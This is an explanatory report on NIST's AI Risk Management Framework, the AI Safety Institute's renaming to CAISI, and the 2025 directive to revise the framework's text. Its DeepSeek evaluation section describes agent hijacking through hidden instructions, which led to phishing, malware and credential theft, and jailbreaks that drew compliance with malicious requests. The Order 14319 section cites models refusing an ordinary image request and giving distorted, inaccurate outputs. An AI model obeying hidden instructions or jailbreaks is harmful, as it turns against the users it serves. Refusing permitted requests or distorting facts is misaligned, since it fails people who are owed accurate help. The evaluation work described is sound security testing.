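# The NIST AI Risk Management Framework and its resource center since January 2025

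## The framework, the resource center and the order revoked in January 2025

The AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) is voluntary guidance for organizations that design, develop, deploy or use artificial intelligence. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement and standards agency in the US Department of Commerce, published version 1.0 on January 26, 2023. Two months later it opened a website, the Trustworthy and Responsible AI Resource Center (AIRC), to help organizations apply the framework.

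On January 20, 2025, President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, President Biden's October 2023 order on AI, which had directed much of NIST's recent AI work. Congress had called for the AI RMF separately, in a January 2021 law, and NIST had finished it nine months before Biden signed the order.

### What the framework recommends

In NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023), the agency explains why it treats AI apart from ordinary software. AI systems may learn from data that change over time, sometimes unexpectedly, and the harm they do depends partly on who runs them and in what setting. NIST therefore wrote the framework for every sector and every kind of use. Part 1 covers how to think about risk and sets out seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. In the full text, which appears in AGORA's *NIST AI Risk Management Framework* (2023), part of an archive of AI policy documents, NIST explains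 them roughly as follows:

- valid and reliable: evidence shows that the system meets the requirements of its intended use, and it performs without failure for a given time under given conditions
- safe: under defined conditions it does not endanger human life, health, property or the environment
- secure and resilient: it resists attacks such as poisoned training data or theft of the model, and it recovers from unexpected events
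- accountable and transparent: people who deal with the system can get information about it and its outputs
- explainable and interpretable: they can learn how it reached a decision and what the output means for them
- privacy-enhanced: its design protects anonymity, confidentiality and control over personal information
- fair, with harmful bias managed: its developers and operators address discrimination and bias, including bias that arises without any prejudice or discriminatory intent

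These can conflict. For example, techniques that protect privacy can make a system less accurate when data are sparse, which can in turn affect fairness. NIST leaves such cases to the organization's judgment and asks that the reasoning be open and justifiable.

Part 2, the Core, contains the recommendations. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) divides them into four functions, the functions into 19 categories, and the categories into 72 subcategories. Each subcategory briefly describes an outcome that an organization should reach.

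| Function | What the organization does | Categories | Subcategories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Govern | Sets policies, responsibilities and a tolerance for risk | 6 | 19 |
| Map | Establishes a system's purpose, setting and likely impacts | 5 | 18 |
| Measure | Tests the system and tracks its risks | 4 | 22 |
| Manage | Ranks the risks, responds to them and monitors the result | 4 | 13 |

Govern applies across the organization, while the other three functions can apply to one system at one stage of its life. NIST expects most users to start with govern, go on to map, then measure or manage, and revisit the functions repeatedly. For a single system, an organization might use Map 5.1 to estimate the likelihood and size of each impact from past experience and public incident reports. Under Measure 1.1 it would then pick metrics, beginning with the most significant risks, and write down any risk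 it cannot measure. Under Manage 1.1 it would decide whether the system achieves its purpose and whether to proceed. Under Manage 2.4 it would make sure someone has both the means and the responsibility to deactivate a system that departs from its intended use.

The framework is voluntary, so an organization can adopt all, some or none of its 72 subcategories. NIST says the actions are not a checklist and not necessarily an ordered set of steps. NIST also sets no passing score, and each organization chooses its own metrics, thresholds and tolerance for risk. No federal agency enforces the framework, but state laws may give a company a legal reason to follow it. Fryc's *Incentives or Obligations?*, an analysis for the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, describes state legislatures that point AI developers and deployers to the AI RMF or to ISO 42001, an international standard for managing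 AI.

### What the resource center holds

NIST launched AIRC on March 30, 2023, during the week of the White House Summit for Democracy. According to NIST's announcement, the first version offered the AI RMF, the first complete edition of its Playbook, a glossary, a tracker of AI standards around the world and a hub for metrics. NIST's *About the Center* describes a "one-stop-shop" that would grow to include software tools and educational materials, with content tailored to each visitor's role.

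The resource center has the framework as web pages, one for each chapter and appendix. The Playbook suggests actions for achieving each of the framework's subcategories. NIST invites organizations to use as many or as few of these suggestions as they like, and planned to update the Playbook about twice a year.

AIRC also carries crosswalks, documents that match the elements of the AI RMF to those of another standard or framework, so that an organization already following one can see how much of the other it already meets. NIST's *Crosswalk Documents* lists mappings to several international standards and to guidance from Japan, South Korea and Singapore. Most came from outside organizations, such as Microsoft, which wrote the one for ISO 42001. NIST staff check that a submission describes the AI RMF accurately, maps it to a resource that anyone can read for free and contains no advertising,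 but a listing does not imply endorsement.

The last main part is a collection of use cases from government, industry and academia. The City of San José compared its procedures for approving AI systems with the framework's four functions and found four key gaps in its governance. Workday, a business software company, reports in a success story hosted by NIST that its responsible AI team is building templates and standard operating procedures from the framework. These are the organizations' own accounts, and NIST's *Use Cases* states that the agency does not validate any organization's approach. The accounts are good evidence that organizations use the AI RMF but much weaker evidence that using it reduces harm.

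### A statute older than the order

The legal basis for the AI RMF is the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which became law on January 1, 2021. According to the notes in the U.S. Code's *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative* chapter, the Act added section 278h-1 to title 15. That section gave NIST's director two years to work with public and private organizations to "develop, and periodically update" a voluntary risk management framework for trustworthy AI, so Congress chose to make the framework voluntary. The framework must provide standards and best practices for developing trustworthy systems, assessing their trustworthiness and mitigating their risks. It must also establish common definitions for terms such as explainability. The CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022 repeated the call for a framework.

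NIST worked on the document for about 18 months, with a formal request for information, two public drafts and three workshops. It published the framework in January 2023, just over three weeks after the two-year mark, and launched AIRC in March. Both already existed when Biden signed Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. The order (Federal Register, 2023) cites the AI RMF by its publication number, NIST AI 100-1, and directs NIST to write a "companion resource" to it for generative AI, meaning models that produce text, images and other content.

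The revocation could not end the duty to maintain a framework, because that duty comes from a statute. A president can cancel a predecessor's executive order, but only Congress can repeal a statute. Eight months later, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress, published *Federal Efforts Guided by Requirements and Advisory Groups* (2025). The report notes the revocation and still lists developing and updating the framework among the current duties of the Commerce Department, through NIST.

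Congress required NIST to have a framework and keep it up to date but left most of the wording to the agency, so a president who cannot abolish the AI RMF can still press NIST to rewrite it.

The AI RMF's generative AI companion, the Generative AI Profile (NIST AI 600-1), has a weaker legal basis because no statute specifically requires it. NIST released it on July 26, 2024, the 270-day deadline set by Biden's Order 14110. In NIST's usage, a profile applies the AI RMF to a particular technology or sector. This one describes 12 risks that generative AI creates or makes worse, and actions that organizations can take against them. Because it uses the same four functions as the AI RMF, NIST can reasonably treat it as part of the framework that Congress told it to maintain, with or without the order.

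### What Biden had asked of NIST

NIST's web page *Executive Order on Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2025), as it stood in January 2025, lists nine tasks, most with a 270-day deadline. NIST's *Carrying Out Executive Order 14110* (2024) describes the status of the resulting documents in October 2024. All nine tasks lost their presidential mandate when the order was revoked on January 20, 2025, but NIST had already finished several of them.

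| Task under Order 14110 | Result by January 2025 | What the revocation left |
|---|---|---|
| Companion to the AI RMF for generative AI | Generative AI Profile, final, July 2024 | Finished guidance |
| Companion to NIST's framework for secure software development | SP 800-218A, final, July 2024 | Finished guidance |
| Report on labeling, authenticating and detecting AI-made content | NIST AI 100-4, final, November 2024 | Finished report |
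| Plan for global engagement on AI standards | NIST AI 100-5, final, July 2024 | Finished plan, with no order to carry it out |
| Guidelines for evaluating differential privacy, a mathematical way to limit what data reveal about individuals | Draft, December 2023 | A draft with no order behind it |
| Guidelines for red-teaming, the practice of probing a system for flaws | Related draft on misuse of powerful models, NIST AI 800-1, July 2024 | A draft with no order behind it |
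| Guidance and benchmarks for evaluating harmful capabilities | A continuing initiative | Work without its mandate |
| Testing environments, with the Energy Department and the National Science Foundation | Continuing work | Work with a separate basis in the CHIPS and Science Act |
| Guidelines for suppliers of synthetic DNA and similar products | Partnership with a research consortium from February 2024 | Work without its mandate |

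The draft on misuse came from the AI Safety Institute (AISI), which the Commerce Department had set up within NIST. In October 2024 the White House announced that agencies had completed, on schedule, every action due in the order's first year. For some tasks, including this one, "completed" meant that a draft was out, but the announcement was broadly right about the timing. The revocation came after most of the deadlines and recalled none of the finished publications. NIST had issued them as voluntary guidance in its own name, and they stand until NIST withdraws them.

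NIST also lost two ways its voluntary guidance might have gained legal force. One concerned dual-use foundation models, which are large general-purpose models that could pose serious security risks, for instance by helping non-experts make biological weapons. Biden had told the Commerce Department to require developers of these models to report the results of red-team tests based on NIST's guidance. Until Commerce set its own criteria, the requirement covered any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, with a lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological data.

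The other route was through critical infrastructure, such as power grids and banks. The Department of Homeland Security had 180 days to incorporate the AI RMF, as appropriate, into safety guidelines for the owners and operators. Within 240 days after the guidelines were completed, White House officials were to coordinate steps by the responsible agencies to make all or part of them mandatory. The department issued guidelines in 2024, but Trump's revocation removed the instruction to make them mandatory. In practice, this left the AI RMF voluntary, as Congress had made it.

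### The two Trump orders and the review

Trump revoked Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, through section 2(ggg) of Executive Order 14148. In Order 14179, of January 23, he declared it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" and directed his advisers for science, AI and national security to immediately review everything agencies had done under Order 14110. The advisers were to identify any action that conflicted with the new policy or stood in its way. The heads of the agencies concerned would then suspend, revise or rescind it, or propose to do so, "as appropriate and consistent with applicable law". The notes to the U.S. Code's *Definitions* section reproduce Order 14179 in full.

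This review covered actions taken under Order 14110, which included the Generative AI Profile and the other documents in the table. The AI RMF was outside the review's scope because it was published nine months before the order.

In Order 14179, Trump gave the Office of Management and Budget 60 days to revise two memoranda on how agencies use and buy AI, and GAO reports that the office replaced both in April 2025. No comparable result is on record for NIST. NIST's list *AI Congressional Mandates, Executive Orders and Actions*, last updated in March 2026, marks Order 14110 as rescinded and mentions the review, but doesn't give its outcome or say whether the advisers singled out any NIST document.

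NIST's website shows mostly continuity. In May 2025, four months into the review, NIST (2025) posted a crosswalk between the Generative AI Profile and AI Verify, Singapore's testing framework for AI, which suggests that it was not planning to withdraw the profile. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page still presented the profile during a later lapse in federal funding. Even NIST's announcement of Biden's order, *Department of Commerce to Undertake Key Responsibilities* (2023), remained online, with an update stamp of August 24, 2026.

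One small difference is that in January 2025 NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) page carried a notice about a State Department guide to AI and human rights, and the later version of the overview does not. NIST may have removed the notice because of the change in policy, or just because it was old.

Order 14179 also gave Trump's advisers 180 days to write an action plan for AI. The White House published the plan on July 23, 2025, and the administration used it, rather than the review, to address the text of the AI RMF.

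## The AI Safety Institute becomes the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, 2025

The Commerce Department renamed NIST's AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and rewrote its duties before the White House published its action plan in July 2025. The institute had never been in charge of the AI RMF, so responsibility for the framework did not change, but the new name and duties were an early sign of what the administration wanted from NIST's work on AI.

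### The institute up to the end of 2024

Commerce set up the AI Safety Institute (AISI) within NIST in November 2023, days after Biden signed Executive Order 14110. According to a memorandum between Commerce and the Department of Energy (2024), the institute's purpose was to evaluate advanced AI models directly, research better ways of evaluating them, and publish guidance for the safe, secure and trustworthy development and use of AI.

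According to the memorandum, Commerce acted at the direction of Biden and his commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo. Congress was not involved. The House Science Committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026) mentions a 2024 bill to authorize a similar center. The committee passed the bill, but Congress did not enact it. AISI therefore lacked the statutory protection that the AI RMF has, so a new secretary could rename it and change its duties without new legislation.

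In its first year, the institute released draft guidance on the misuse of powerful models and signed testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said the institute would test the company's models before widespread deployment (Campus Technology, *NIST's U.S. AI Safety Institute Announces Research Collaboration with Anthropic and OpenAI*, 2024). Both agreements were voluntary, and the institute had no power to block a release.

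### New terms for the research consortium

AISI also worked on research with a consortium of outside organizations. When NIST announced the consortium in November 2023, it welcomed any organization "interested in AI safety" that could contribute expertise, products, data or models. The founding notice in the Federal Register (2023) required each member to sign a cooperative research and development agreement, the usual contract for joint work between a federal laboratory and outside partners.

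The notice's list of what consortium members could contribute, as reproduced by the American Economic Association, includes "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness", along with fields such as red-teaming, psychometrics and economic analysis. Members could also offer models, data or products that would support trustworthy systems through the AI RMF.

In early March 2025 NIST sent members an updated agreement. According to Biometric Update, a trade publication, NIST told its partners to stop mentioning AI safety, responsible AI or AI fairness in their objectives. The new terms added reducing "ideological bias", a phrase from Trump's Executive Order 14179. A month later Whitford (2025), in *Trump's US AI priorities highlight messy interplay of science, politics*, wrote that the president's directive on ideological bias was starting to reach government scientists and their partners at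 NIST, which had long guarded its apolitical reputation.

The evidence for the new wording comes from press reports about the agreement NIST sent to consortium members. The agreement covered joint work with the institute and did not amend any NIST publication. Fairness remained one of the AI RMF's seven characteristics of trustworthy AI, so NIST continued to advise organizations to manage harmful bias after removing AI fairness from the consortium's objectives.

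NIST relaunched the group in 2026 as the NIST Artificial Intelligence Consortium. NIST says in its FAQ that it expects much of the earlier work to continue, with more attention to measurement, standards, investment, security and "economically beneficial adoption". Existing members had to sign another amendment, and NIST restarted the consortium's task group on chemical and biological security.

### The statement of June 3, 2025

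Trump's commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that AISI would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" and promised that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards". He also promised that commercial AI would "remain secure to our national security standards". In an opinion piece written the next day, Carvao (2025) found this language somewhat contradictory. It is also unclear which AISI standards had limited anyone, since the institute's guidance was voluntary and its main document for developers was still a draft.

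Lutnick made CAISI the main point of contact in government for companies that want to test commercial AI systems or do joint research on them. He gave it six duties:

- develop guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems, and help industry write voluntary standards
- make voluntary agreements with AI developers and evaluators, and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons
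- assess the capabilities of US and adversary systems, the adoption of foreign systems and the state of international competition
- look for security flaws and "malign foreign influence" in adversaries' systems, including backdoors, which are hidden ways to control a system or get into it
- develop and carry out evaluations with other agencies, including the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments and the intelligence agencies
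- represent US interests against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments, and work for US dominance of international AI standards

The institute now has a third name, the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, and its NIST page lists the same six duties with "SI" in place of "AI".

### A new name or a new mission

Some observers thought little had changed except the name. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, a post for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, presented the announcement as a continuation of the institute's core mission and credited bipartisan support for it. By contrast, Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025) described a pivot toward national security and deregulation. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands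 its AI Safety Institute* (2025) took a position in between, describing an institute that paid more attention to the potential of commercial AI but kept evaluating safety and vulnerabilities.

The duties support both views in part.

| Work | AISI, 2023–2024 | CAISI, from June 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreements with developers | Voluntary, with Anthropic and OpenAI | Voluntary, with developers and evaluators | Continued |
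| Testing of advanced models | Direct evaluations, within a general concern for safety | Evaluations focused on national security risks | Continued, with a narrower purpose |
| Guidance | For safe, secure and trustworthy AI | For the security of AI systems | Narrowed |
| Foreign models | Not among the stated purposes | Two of the six duties | New |
| Work abroad | Planned cooperation with allied countries | Opposition to foreign regulation, US dominance of standards | New aims |

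None of the six duties mentions safety, fairness, privacy or trustworthiness. In practice, less was lost than the wording implies, because much of AISI's work in 2024 already concerned the misuse of powerful models. CAISI also continued to cooperate with allies; a NIST news list includes its joint work with Britain's AI Security Institute.

The duties concerning adversaries' systems and foreign regulation are harder to explain as a simple renaming. They have the institute help the United States compete economically and militarily, which was not among AISI's stated purposes. Lutnick appears to have kept the testing operation but given it a different mission.

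### The evaluation of DeepSeek

CAISI's evaluation of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, shows its new priorities. The White House's July action plan had asked for evaluations of leading Chinese models, and CAISI published this one on September 30, 2025. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. It used 19 benchmarks, including public ones and others it had built with universities and federal agencies.

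The best US model beat DeepSeek's best model, V3.1, on almost every benchmark. The gap was largest in software engineering and cybersecurity, where the best US model solved over 20% more tasks. CAISI also found that one US model cost 35% less on average than V3.1 for similar performance across 13 benchmarks. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identifies the cheaper model as GPT-5 mini.

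Two of the security tests produced much larger differences. In an agent hijacking attack, someone hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads while it works for a user. Agents built on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than agents built on leading US models. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details. CAISI also tried jailbreaking, which means wording a request so that a model ignores its safety training. When CAISI used one common jailbreaking technique, R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the US models.

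CAISI also asked the models politically sensitive questions and checked the answers for inaccurate or misleading narratives of the Chinese Communist Party. DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many as the US models did. CAISI later evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot, using a score that NIST describes as the average share of the party's talking points that a model's answers agree with. Kimi agreed with about 26% of the talking points in Chinese and 7% in English. These scores can't be compared directly with the earlier ones because the later evaluation used a larger set of questions. The test covers only one party's narratives, so a low score does not mean that a model is politically neutral.

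In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, the software developer Eric Hartford attacks the report as a security scare and points out that it gives no evidence of malicious code, backdoors or data theft by DeepSeek's models. That is a fair objection to Lutnick's remark, in NIST's announcement, that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". It does not undermine the test results, which concern how easily an outsider can misuse or mislead the models, whether or not DeepSeek hid anything in them.

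The choice of models also limits the comparison. All four US models came from two companies, and Hansen (2025) notes that they did not include Grok, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI that had been found to produce misinformation and hateful language. According to *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025), CAISI ran downloaded copies of the DeepSeek models instead of using the company's own service. The results therefore apply best to businesses that run the models themselves, and show little about how DeepSeek's service filters requests or handles user data.

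CAISI's follow-up gives some reason to trust its measurements, because it includes a result that an institute producing only publicity for American AI would have had little reason to publish. In May 2026 NIST put DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind the leading US models, but this time the cost comparison favored DeepSeek. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports that V4 was more cost-efficient than GPT-5.4 mini, the most cost-competitive US model, on five of seven benchmarks.

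### Why the framework did not move

A different part of NIST is responsible for the AI RMF. According to NIST's page for the framework, the AI program of its Information Technology Laboratory (ITL) leads the work. ITL, one of NIST's six laboratories, covers computing in general, including cybersecurity, cryptography and statistics. It began working on the framework before AISI existed.

Broadly, CAISI tests advanced models, deals with their developers and looks for threats to national security, while ITL's AI program writes general guidance on managing risk for organizations of every kind. Their work overlaps on standards. In his statement, Lutnick kept CAISI inside NIST and told it to work with ITL on voluntary standards and on the US position in international standards bodies. The later version of the duties, under the CAISSI name, refers to "NIST staff" where the 2025 text named ITL, though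 this may be only an editorial change.

CAISI also receives less than half of NIST's AI funding. In an April 2026 letter about the next year's funding, U.S. House members (2026) put the 2026 appropriation for AI research and measurement at $55 million, including $10 million for CAISI.

### Staff and money

In February 2025 the administration was firing probationary employees, mostly recent hires, across the government. Axios (2025) reported that most of the staff at the new AISI were on probation. Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported that all of NIST's probationary employees expected to lose their jobs and that the cuts would gut the institute. The administration had also left AISI employees out of its delegation to an AI summit in Paris, where Vice President Vance dismissed "hand-wringing about safety".

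The firings on March 3 were much smaller, with NIST dismissing 73 probationary employees, 42 of them in the offices that handle semiconductor subsidies. Axios (2025) reported that none were technical staff. Lutnick may have had some influence on this. Fortune (2025) reported that he had strongly praised NIST at his confirmation hearing, particularly its work on AI.

In June the administration asked Congress for deeper cuts. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025) proposed cutting the laboratory programs by $125.5 million, or 17%, and eliminating 556 positions, though it named AI as a priority. By early 2026 Congress was working on a $13 million cut instead, according to CyberScoop's *NIST officials detail impact of staff cuts on encryption and other priorities* (2026).

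NIST still lost more than 700 positions after Trump took office, through resignations and similar programs, ITL director Kevin Stine told an advisory board in early 2026. ITL had lost about 89 employees in a year, nearly a quarter of its staff, leaving 289. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the 2025 departures included ITL's Computer Security Division chief, Matthew Scholl, along with two of the division's group leaders and roughly ten colleagues.

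Stine's figures cover the whole laboratory, and it is unclear how many of the departures came from the AI program. Meanwhile, NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* shows its AI budget growing from $51 million in 2025 to $56 million in 2026, and its AI positions from 81 to 93. These totals include CAISI, so they don't show whether the framework's own staff grew or shrank. Stine said that ITL was concentrating its remaining resources on new technologies and the administration's priorities. From July 2025, those priorities included revising the AI RMF.

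## The July 2025 directive and the text it targets

In its only sentence on the text of the AI RMF, the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) directs the Commerce Department, acting through NIST, to revise the framework to "eliminate references to misinformation, Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion, and climate change". A footnote cites only AI RMF 1.0.

The sentence comes under the heading "Ensure that Frontier AI Protects Free Speech and American Values". The White House argues that AI will play a large part in education, work and the media, so developers should build it with free expression in mind and government policy should not interfere. It also wants the AI that agencies buy to reflect "truth rather than social engineering agendas".

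This reasoning applies to misinformation, because official guidance on false claims may discourage lawful speech. It also applies to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), if one regards DEI as a social engineering agenda. It doesn't explain why climate change is on the list. In the plan's introduction, the White House promises to keep rejecting "radical climate dogma", but that passage is about building AI infrastructure and its energy supply.

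### A recommendation without a deadline

The directive is one of the plan's "Recommended Policy Actions". The plan carries the names of three advisers, Michael Kratsios, David Sacks and Marco Rubio, and is not an executive order. Analysts at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) wrote that the plan's key proposals are just proposals, limited to what federal agencies can do with their existing tools.

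The sentence about the AI RMF gives no deadline or procedure. The law firm Akin Gump reported in *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders* that officials expected to implement the plan's policies within six to twelve months. That would have meant July 2026 at the latest, but the expectation covered the whole plan and did not legally bind NIST.

Still, NIST is part of the Commerce Department, which answers to the president, so a White House recommendation carries weight there. NIST later wrote that the plan had "tasked" it with the revision. Because Congress had left most of the wording to NIST, the White House could ask for these edits without new legislation.

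The directive did not specify the size of the revision. Under NIST's numbering, a minor revision would produce version 1.1, while a major one would start a new generation of the framework and its companion documents. In either case, NIST promised to record the date and a description of the change in a version control table.

### The procurement order

The White House listed two other actions under the same heading. One was for CAISI to evaluate Chinese models for censorship and agreement with Chinese Communist Party talking points, which CAISI did in its DeepSeek evaluation. The other was to update procurement guidelines so that the government contracts only with large language model (LLM) developers whose systems are objective and free from "top-down ideological bias".

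Trump acted on the procurement item the same day with Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025). In it he calls DEI "an existential threat to reliable AI" and gives three examples from unnamed models. One changed the race or sex of the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings when users asked for images. Another refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people but complied for people of other races. A third generated a response that a user should not misgender someone even to stop a nuclear apocalypse.

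The order tells agencies to buy only LLMs that meet two "Unbiased AI Principles":

- truth-seeking: the model answers factual questions truthfully, puts accuracy and objectivity first, and acknowledges uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory
- ideological neutrality: the model does not manipulate answers in favor of "ideological dogmas such as DEI", and developers do not intentionally build in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them

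Unlike the revision directive, the order has deadlines and consequences. Trump gave the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) 120 days to write guidance, after which agencies had to put the principles into new LLM contracts. If an agency ends a contract because the vendor failed to comply and did not fix the problem in a reasonable time, the vendor pays to decommission the model.

OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) came out on December 11, three weeks late. OMB gave agencies until March 11, 2026, to update their procurement policies. At a minimum, they must ask vendors for an acceptable use policy, documentation of the model, resources for users and a way to report outputs that violate the principles. Agencies may also ask for more, such as the system's standing instructions, its content filters and the results of the vendor's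 own tests for bias. The memo expires after two years unless OMB extends it.

OMB left out the words "such as DEI" when it restated the neutrality principle. The omission has little legal effect because the order still stands, but it gives contracting officers a broader test, covering any partisan bias.

Hickok (2026), in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, supports the principles but doubts that the memo can enforce them. Hickok objects that OMB lets vendors evaluate their own models and requires agencies to modify existing contracts only "to the extent practicable", although most leading developers already had contracts. OMB does say that an agency should make the change before it uses an option to extend a contract, but Hickok's point still holds for contracts with a long time to run, such as the 18-month agreement that xAI signed in September 2025.

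None of this changed the AI RMF. The order concerns what agencies buy, and OMB excluded agencies' work on general standards and methods for testing AI, which covers much of what NIST does. Any effect of the revision directive would therefore appear in NIST's own documents.

### What the AI RMF contains

A search of NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) finds references to only one of the three subjects. The counts below cover the full text and tables but not the labels inside diagrams.

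| Subject in the directive | Direct references | Related passages |
|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | None, and none to disinformation | Definition of accuracy (p. 14) |
| Diversity, equity and inclusion | Two, both in the phrase "diversity, equity, inclusion, and accessibility": GOVERN 3 (p. 23) and Appendix A (p. 35) | "Equity" on its own (pp. 10, 17); "equitable" or "inequitable" (pp. 1, 2); diverse teams (including pp. 9, 10, 20, 23, 25, 26, 41); fairness and bias in MEASURE 2.11 (p. 30) |
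| Climate change | None; the word "climate" does not occur | The environment, the planet or sustainability (pp. 1, 2, 4, 8–10, 14, 26, 30, 37, 39), including MEASURE 2.12 (p. 30) |

When the plan came out, CSET pointed out that the framework does not mention misinformation or disinformation. It does not mention climate change either. If NIST followed the directive literally, it would remove two phrases from a document of more than 40 pages.

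The more important phrase is in GOVERN 3, one of the framework's 19 categories, where NIST asks organizations to prioritize workforce diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility when they manage AI risks. One of its two subcategories, GOVERN 3.1, calls for a diverse team to inform decisions about risk, and NIST's examples of diversity are demographics, disciplines, experience, expertise and backgrounds. The other, GOVERN 3.2, calls for policies that define people's roles in working with AI systems and overseeing them, and has little to do with DEI.

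The other phrase is in Appendix A, in a list of people who may help design a system. The list includes experts in diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility, along with data scientists, human factors experts and others.

Two subcategories cover related subjects without using the directive's words. Under MEASURE 2.11, an organization evaluates fairness and bias and documents the results. Under MEASURE 2.12, it assesses and documents the environmental impact and sustainability of training and managing AI models. Neither subcategory mentions carbon emissions.

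The passages on equity are short. NIST lists equity among the values that outside groups can help an organization balance (p. 10) and writes that fairness "includes concerns for equality and equity" (p. 17). In the executive summary, NIST warns that AI can worsen inequitable outcomes without proper controls, and adds that it can reduce them when those controls are in place.

Much of the environmental language comes from international standards. NIST takes its definitions of sustainability and social responsibility from separate ISO documents. Its definition of a safe system, which mentions the environment, also comes from ISO. The "People & Planet" part of its AI lifecycle diagram is adapted from the OECD. Deleting these passages would make the framework match the standards less closely, and NIST has promised to keep the two aligned.

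### The Generative AI Profile and the Playbook

The Generative AI Profile does mention misinformation. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Latest NIST Guidance Identifies Generative AI Risks and Corresponding Mitigation Strategies* (2024), a law firm's summary, lists "information integrity" as one of the profile's risks. The concern is that generative AI makes it easier to produce and spread content that does not separate fact from opinion or fiction, which may help people run large disinformation and misinformation campaigns.

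The profile also comes closer to referring to climate change. Its section on environmental impacts covers carbon emissions and includes an estimate that training a single LLM can emit as much carbon as 300 round-trip flights between San Francisco and New York. Few people would discuss carbon emissions for any reason other than climate change, though a strict reader could say that mentioning them is not a reference to it.

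The White House therefore cited a document that never mentions misinformation and left out a companion document that does. Its staff may have been thinking of NIST's AI guidance as a whole, or they may not have checked the wording. NIST has to decide whether "the NIST AI Risk Management Framework" means the 2023 document alone or includes its profiles. The footnote supports the narrower reading, but the instruction about misinformation would then have no text to change.

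The Playbook raises a similar question, because NIST describes it as a companion to the AI RMF but the White House did not cite it. If NIST deleted a subcategory such as GOVERN 3.1 or MEASURE 2.12, it would also have to remove or move the Playbook's matching suggestions. If it only reworded the title of GOVERN 3, most of the suggestions could stay. The Playbook is easier to change than the framework, since NIST accepts comments on it at any time.

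### A narrow edit and a wide edit

How much guidance the directive would remove depends on what counts as a "reference". NIST would delete only the named words on a narrow reading, but also the practices connected with them on a wide one. The edits in this table are illustrations and do not come from any NIST draft.

| Provision | Narrow edit | Wide edit |
|---|---|---|
| GOVERN 3, category title | Becomes "Workforce accessibility processes are prioritized", with the rest unchanged | Deleted |
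| GOVERN 3.1, diverse teams | Unchanged | Deleted |
| GOVERN 3.2, roles in human oversight | Unchanged | Kept, but moved to another category, such as GOVERN 2 on accountability |
| MEASURE 2.12, environmental impact | Unchanged | Deleted |

The narrow edit would have almost no practical effect. NIST would still advise organizations to form teams of people with different demographics and backgrounds, and to assess the environmental impact of their models. The new title of GOVERN 3 would not match its contents well, so NIST would probably want to write a better one.

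The wide edit would leave 70 of the 72 subcategories and 18 of the 19 categories intact. Organizations would keep the guidance on human oversight but lose the advice on who should take part in decisions about risk. To be consistent, NIST would also have to change MAP 1.2, which calls for demographic diversity among the people who establish a system's context. NIST could compromise by striking "demographics" from GOVERN 3.1 and keeping the other four kinds of diversity.

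If MEASURE 2.12 were removed, no subcategory would specifically cover environmental assessment of training. Some related guidance would remain, because MAP 1.1 includes considering a system's effects on "the planet" and the definition of safety includes the environment. The directive places no requirements on companies, so they could still measure their energy use, but those that relied on NIST's list would have less reason to do so.

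### The case for the directive

The free speech argument that Kratsios, Sacks and Rubio make in the plan has little to do with AI RMF 1.0, in which NIST does not ask organizations to remove false claims or restrict what users may say. The argument is more relevant to the Generative AI Profile, because even voluntary guidance can influence what developers filter, particularly when it comes from the government, and people disagree about which claims are misinformation. But Davis Wright Tremaine describes the profile's concern as large campaigns and content that blurs fact and fiction. Deleting the word "misinformation" would not remove that risk, and developers would still need a name for it.

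In Order 14319, Trump argues that DEI makes AI less accurate. His example of the altered historical figures describes a real kind of failure, in which a developer's attempt to make outputs more diverse produces false ones. It isn't clear that the AI RMF encourages this. GOVERN 3 concerns the people who manage risk, and its text sets no target for the race or sex of people in a model's outputs. NIST also treats validity and reliability as necessary for trustworthiness, and defines accuracy as closeness to true values. A model that draws the Founding Fathers inaccurately in answer to a historical question would do badly on that measure.

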